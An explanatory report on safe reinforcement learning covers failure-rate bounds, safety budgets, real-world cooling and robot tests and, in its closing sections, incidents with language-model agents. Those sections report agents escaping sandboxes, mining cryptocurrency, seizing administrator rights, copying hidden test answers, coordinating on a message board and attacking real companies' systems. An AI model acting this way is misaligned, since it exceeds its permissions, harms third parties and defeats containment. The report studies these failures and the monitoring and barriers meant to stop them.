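Engineers can also test a finished policy without assuming anything about smoothness. If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. The table shows how many failure-free trials are needed to lower the bound to a given rate.

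| Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Duration at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 21 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 5.7 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Even a policy that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. The trials must also resemble later use, and the policy must not change during them. A learning agent changes its policy after almost every episode, so a training record without failures does not establish the final policy's failure rate.

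Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a more general version of this calculation. They record N runs of a trained policy and fit a boundary between states that lead to safe runs and states that may not. If the boundary has m adjustable parameters and k runs violate the safety rule, the failure rate is below p with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

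C(k + m − 1, k) × P( at most k + m − 1 failures in N runs ) ≤ δ.

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and P is the probability for a policy that fails at rate p. With one parameter and no violations, the condition becomes (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> ≤ δ, the formula behind the 3/n rule. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, this gives a bound of 0.7%. The bound rises to 2.4% if the boundary has 11 parameters, because a flexible boundary can fit the recorded runs by chance. With one parameter and 50 violations, the bound is about 7.5%.

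Prashant and Easwaran computed a strict and a lenient estimate of the violation rate from 1,000 runs at δ = 0.001. After 100,000 training episodes with PPO, the estimates were 21% and 48% on cart-pole, and 11% and 41% on the four-legged Ant robot. They then trained for another 100,000 episodes, choosing starting states likely to lead into the region where the strict and lenient boundaries differed. This narrowed the range to 10% to 15% on cart-pole and 9% to 18% on Ant. Ordinary PPO with the same number of extra episodes ended at 21% to 43% on cart-pole and 20% to 45% on Ant. Targeted training helped, but a policy that may fail in one run out of ten is still far too dangerous for most machines. All the runs took place in simulation, where collecting 200,000 training episodes is easy.

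### What a tighter budget costs in return

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the CRAX tasks with safety budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to each budget, but return fell much more when the budget was lowered from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was raised to 35.

In theory, for the best possible policies, tightening a budget loses at least as much return as loosening it by the same amount gains. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the best policy for a budget of 15 and the best one for 35 has an expected cost of at most 25, so the best return for a budget of 25 is at least the average of the other two. If the best returns for 15 and 35 are 100 and 200, the best return for 25 is at least 150. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 then loses at least 50, while loosening it to 35 gains at most 50. Each further cut usually reduces the return by more than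 the last, and someone who sets a budget can check this by training policies for several budgets in a simulator.

### When can computing replace trials?

A PPO run of 500 million steps on CRAX's robot-arm task takes 13 minutes on one graphics processor. A physical robot that makes 60 decisions a second, like the race car, would have to run continuously for 96 days to take as many steps. A simulator that is accurate enough can therefore replace almost all real trials, and crashes during training do no damage. A learned model offers the same advantage where it has enough data. With either method, physical properties such as a floor's friction still have to be measured in the real world.

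Reusing recorded steps also takes computing, and it does not always lead to a better policy. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian, which discards its data after each update, with a constrained version of SAC that used each step about 16 times. Each trained for 500 million steps on each of four tasks. The SAC version earned more on two tasks, one only marginally, and less on the other two. On the two where it earned less, it used 5.4 and 0.4 of its budget of 25, so it was probably too cautious.

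More computation can also make a guarantee less restrictive. SBSRL's safety margin Δ is proportional to the distance between the real system and the closest of its sampled models. With 100-step episodes, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, Δ is 200,000 times that distance. To keep the margin at 2, one of the models has to predict every next state to within 0.00001. Sampling more models makes such a close match more likely without requiring extra trials.

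## What has happened when learning agents were trained or tested outside simulation?

Few groups have published detailed accounts of letting an agent learn on real equipment. In the physical cases below, safety came mainly from limits that engineers wrote by hand, an old controller that could take over, or a mechanical support. Language-model agents working on real computers have caused more serious trouble. In 2025 and 2026, three developers disclosed that their agents had reached systems that were off limits.

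### Cooling two commercial buildings

Chiller plants make the cold water that cools large buildings. Hand-written rules normally set how many chillers, pumps and cooling towers run and their target temperatures. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) replaced these rules with a learning agent at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

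The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-technology company Trane, had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the agent learned from the plants' data. It chose twelve settings every five minutes, and its reward was the negative of the energy used. Every day the team retrained the model on all the data collected so far.

Together with the facility managers, the engineers wrote 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings. An agent can always obey a limit on a setting, because the program simply discards any other value. Sensor readings also depend on the weather and on the people in the building, so ten neural networks predicted them for the next 15 minutes. For a reading with an upper limit u, the agent rejected an action unless

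μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ is the standard deviation between them. Suppose the water must stay below 45°F (7.2°C). An action with a prediction of 44.2 ± 0.5 passes, while one with 44.6 ± 0.5 fails.

SOOPER and SBSRL apply the same kind of pessimism, but their theorems require a much wider margin than the one used here. If the errors were normally distributed with this standard deviation, an action that barely passed would violate the limit about 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues could accept a thin margin because the buildings tolerated small violations of the sensor limits.

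Among the actions that passed, the agent usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of its decisions, it explored by favouring actions that looked promising but uncertain, subject to the same limits.

The old rules remained as a fallback and took over automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Staff on either side could also switch the agent off at any time, but only a Trane operator could switch it back on.

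To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the old rules for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after every change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Energy use was about 9% lower under the agent on the campus and 13% lower in the commercial complex. The agent made one decision every five minutes on half the days, or up to about 13,000 decisions per site, of which roughly 650 were exploratory.

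The agent kept the sensor readings within their limits about as often as the old rules did. Both sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too strict. At other times the limits contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action, so the engineers and Trane had to work out which limits the plant needed. The facility managers had never had to write down everything a plant must not do.

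This is good evidence because it compares two controllers on the same plant in similar weather, and the agent beat the old rules even though Trane had tuned them beforehand. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. The tests were also too short for Luo and colleagues to remove safeguards one at a time, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

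One of the agent's strategies shows how much the limits depend on the sensors. The 45°F limit applied to the main sensor's reading, but a sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher. The agent learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to 45°F and saved energy while staying within the limit. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the agent could not have detected that the water was too warm.

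### A newer controller that only gives advice

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the valves that feed chilled water to hotel cooling units. It runs on 104 units in "shadow mode", calculating a command every five minutes that is recorded but not carried out, so its mistakes pose no risk to guests. Shadow mode shows how the new controller's commands differ from the existing controller's, but not how warm the rooms would have become if its commands had been carried out, so Ali and colleagues claim no energy savings.

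Before the agent controls any valve, its commands will have to pass several checks that learning cannot alter. A valve may move by at most 10 percentage points per cycle, so closing a fully open one takes about 50 minutes. The agent also loses control of the valves automatically if its measured violation rate reaches 60%. These limits are loose, since the cap on movement slows a bad decision but still lets the valve close completely, and the violation threshold allows a great deal of discomfort before the agent is cut off.

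As another safeguard, Ali and colleagues gave the agent no bonus for using less energy than a target, because it could have earned one by keeping the valve shut while the room overheated.

Their first version trained the agent on a surrogate model, which predicted the effect of a command from the seven most similar moments in the building's records. The existing controller opens a valve when a room is hot, so open valves coincide with hot rooms in those records. For some units, the surrogate reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect. For most, the predicted temperature did not respond to the valve.

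Luo and colleagues had run into the same problem. The old rules at their sites always reacted to a given situation in the same way, and the settings had little effect on the energy use predicted by networks trained on those records. Ordinary prediction error did not reveal this fault. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the response with what cooling experts expected. They corrected it by using fewer inputs and training only on data from the agent's own period of control, although there was about ten times as much data from the old rules. In this case, a usable model required some exploration on the real plant.

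Ali and colleagues dropped their surrogate. Their new agent learns every night from recorded steps, with a penalty for moving far from the policy already in place, and the team tests each candidate on Sundays held out of the training data. After replaying sixty days of records, they concluded that the agent was fit to take control, but that only live operation could show whether it does better than the existing controller.

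Other groups have also been cautious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) proposed training entirely on prediction models, because trial and error could overheat servers and shut them down. The chlorination controllers ran only on a simulated network. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) warns that simplified assumptions about demand exaggerate simulated savings, and cites field evidence that learned controllers perform worse when conditions change.

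### Learning to walk, and falling

A two-legged robot falls often while it learns, and on real hardware every fall causes wear and requires a reset. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) counted the falls of two simulated humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. To stay close to learning on hardware, they simulated only one robot at a time and used at most 83 minutes of experience.

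The method makes the robot's joints stiffer, so that each command has a more predictable effect. It also mirrors recorded steps at random, so the robot can learn about its right leg from a step with its left. The last column of the table gives the number of falls divided by the time it took to learn to walk.

| Robot and method | Minutes until it walked | Falls | Falls per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
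| G1, full method | 13 | 443 | 34 |
| G1, without mirroring | 21 | 646 | 31 |
| G1, softer joints | 22 | 689 | 31 |
| T1, full method | 13 | 437 | 34 |
| T1, without mirroring | 18 | 583 | 32 |
| T1, softer joints | 66 | 2,567 | 39 |

The robots fell about equally often per minute with every method. The full method led to fewer falls mainly because the robots learned to walk sooner, and 99% of the falls in successful runs came before they could walk. Without either improvement, only half the runs succeeded, and the robots fell more than 2,000 times on average. In this case, better sample efficiency made learning safer without any safety constraint.

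Even 440 falls are a lot for a physical robot. If a person needed 30 seconds to stand the robot up after each fall, the resets would take 3.7 hours, compared with 13 minutes of practice. Bohlinger and Peters have not yet trained the physical robots, whose motion sensors are noisier than the simulated ones.

In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid on hardware, using a robot arm to catch and reset it. The humanoid is 56 centimetres tall and weighs 3.4 kilograms. It walks on a treadmill while the arm holds it by four elastic ropes and measures the forces on them. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls hard to one side, the system counts a failure and the arm lifts it back into position. The arm gradually lowers during training until it carries almost none of the humanoid's weight.

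Hu and colleagues first trained the robot's walking policy in 1,000 simulators with different physics. On the hardware, they kept the policy network fixed and used PPO to adjust only a short list of input numbers that represent the physics. Twenty minutes of real-world training doubled the robot's walking speed. In a different task, the robot learned from scratch to swing on its ropes in 15 minutes, a motion that is hard to simulate because of how the ropes behave.

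The arm limits the damage from failures but does not prevent them, whereas in the race-car experiments the algorithm itself had to keep collisions within a set limit. The arm lets PPO explore freely, but only where a support can catch every failure. Hu and colleagues chose a small, sturdy robot that could practise unattended without damaging itself. They suggest that industrial arms, some of which can lift 600 kilograms, could hold full-sized humanoids in the same way.

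### ROME: unauthorised actions during training

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run programs or open web pages. During training, an automatic test usually determines its reward. The agent explores because the model picks its words partly at random. Those words can be commands, so trying a new action may mean running a program that contacts another computer.

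*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained ROME, a model for programming and other computer tasks. The agent worked in sandboxes, which are meant to isolate its programs from other systems. One morning, the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

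The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring, and their times matched training episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. In one case it had connected to an outside computer in a way that could have bypassed the firewall. It had also used some of the training hardware for mining.

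None of the agent's tasks required this behaviour. The matching logs are strong evidence that the agent was responsible, but it is less clear why it acted this way, since mining does not help complete a programming task. The developers describe the behaviour as a side effect of optimising an agent that uses tools on its own.

In response, they searched all their logs for similar behaviour and built training examples from what they found. Each example gives the agent an ordinary job with an unsafe shortcut, such as a programming task it could finish faster by changing protected system files, and includes a model solution that avoids the shortcut. These examples train the policy itself, whereas the examples of danger in Recovery RL train a separate critic. If the policy still tries something unsafe, therefore, only the sandbox and the firewall are left to stop it.

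### OpenAI: an escape in testing with roots in training

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could hack. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service. They then searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

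A later technical report by OpenAI shows that related behaviour had begun in training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried and failed to gain internet access. Four days later, another agent left a note on a shared service asking other agents for a missing file. Such notes grew into an improvised message board, and by the end of May some agents had reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended.

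Some agents were rewarded for this behaviour, which can reinforce it. One had to recreate a program that it could test but not read, and it found a way to copy the hidden original. Another had to give a post a particular time, which its interface did not allow, so it took administrator rights to make the change. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

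Impossible tasks made the problem worse, because an agent that has run out of permitted actions and does not give up can only try forbidden ones. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

People missed several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test but decided not to halt it. On 5 July, they took the compromised service offline, and over two days they closed the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

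OpenAI is now restricting network access from its research computers and placing risky programs behind two independent network barriers. It has also extended automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning and actions to reinforcement learning runs. Staff are expected to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but a known incident is easier to catch in hindsight than a new kind of escape.

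### Anthropic: an open connection in testing

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. None of the six runs was part of training.

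The agents' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open, so they could reach the internet without breaking out. The models then treated real companies as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real, wrongly decided that everything was simulated, and published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading too much into these three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

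Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who checked 3,000 runs at random would have an 88% chance of finding none of the six. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. It plans to monitor future tests continuously and check its partners' systems more strictly.

### Sandboxes, simulated tools and synthetic experience

In a sandbox, an agent can run real programs and destroy real files, and afterwards the operators delete the whole environment and start a fresh copy. Resetting takes almost no effort, which is a great advantage over a robot. But a reset restores only what is inside the sandbox, so it cannot undo a break-in at another company.

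Simulated tools reduce the danger further, because the agent's actions have no outside effect even if they succeed. ROME's developers built a web shop with real product catalogues where the agent could search, compare and place orders, and they also built artificial file and billing systems. Other language models played the customers. Such tools respond only as programmed, so an agent may learn habits that fail on a real website.

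A learned model can also replace the tools entirely and generate synthetic experience by predicting what a command or a web page would return, much as a video world model predicts camera images. No command runs on any computer. The agent can still learn to exploit the model's errors, as it can with any surrogate. Nor can developers use this training to find security flaws in the computers where the agent will later work.

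Engineers can protect a cooling plant by checking twelve numbers. A language-model agent writes programs, and nobody can list every harmful one in advance, so a sandbox limits what those programs can affect. The sandbox resembles the shield for the hot-water tank, but the proof of the shield's safety relied only on water flows staying within known limits. A sandbox is safe only if its software has no exploitable flaws, and a capable agent may find one. The cooling agent could not change the limits on its settings, but OpenAI's agents took control of part of the system that was supposed to contain them.

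Pausing a software agent when something goes wrong is usually harmless, whereas a walking robot that stops may fall. A building without cooling overheats, so Luo and colleagues needed the old rules as a fallback. But pausing an agent only helps once someone notices the problem.

None of these systems has a formal guarantee that covers everything it does. The cooling agent was certain to obey the 59 limits on its settings, but not the 24 on sensor readings, and there was no proof that the engineers had chosen the right limits. Ali and colleagues can bound how far a single faulty reading changes their temperature forecaster, but that bound implies little about the valves. The race cars come closer to a full guarantee, since theorems cover idealised versions of their algorithms. The walking robot and the language-model agents depend entirely on engineering practice. For the language-model agents,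 this increasingly means several independent barriers, so that one flaw is not enough for an escape. But OpenAI said that the strict controls it introduced right after the break-in slowed research.
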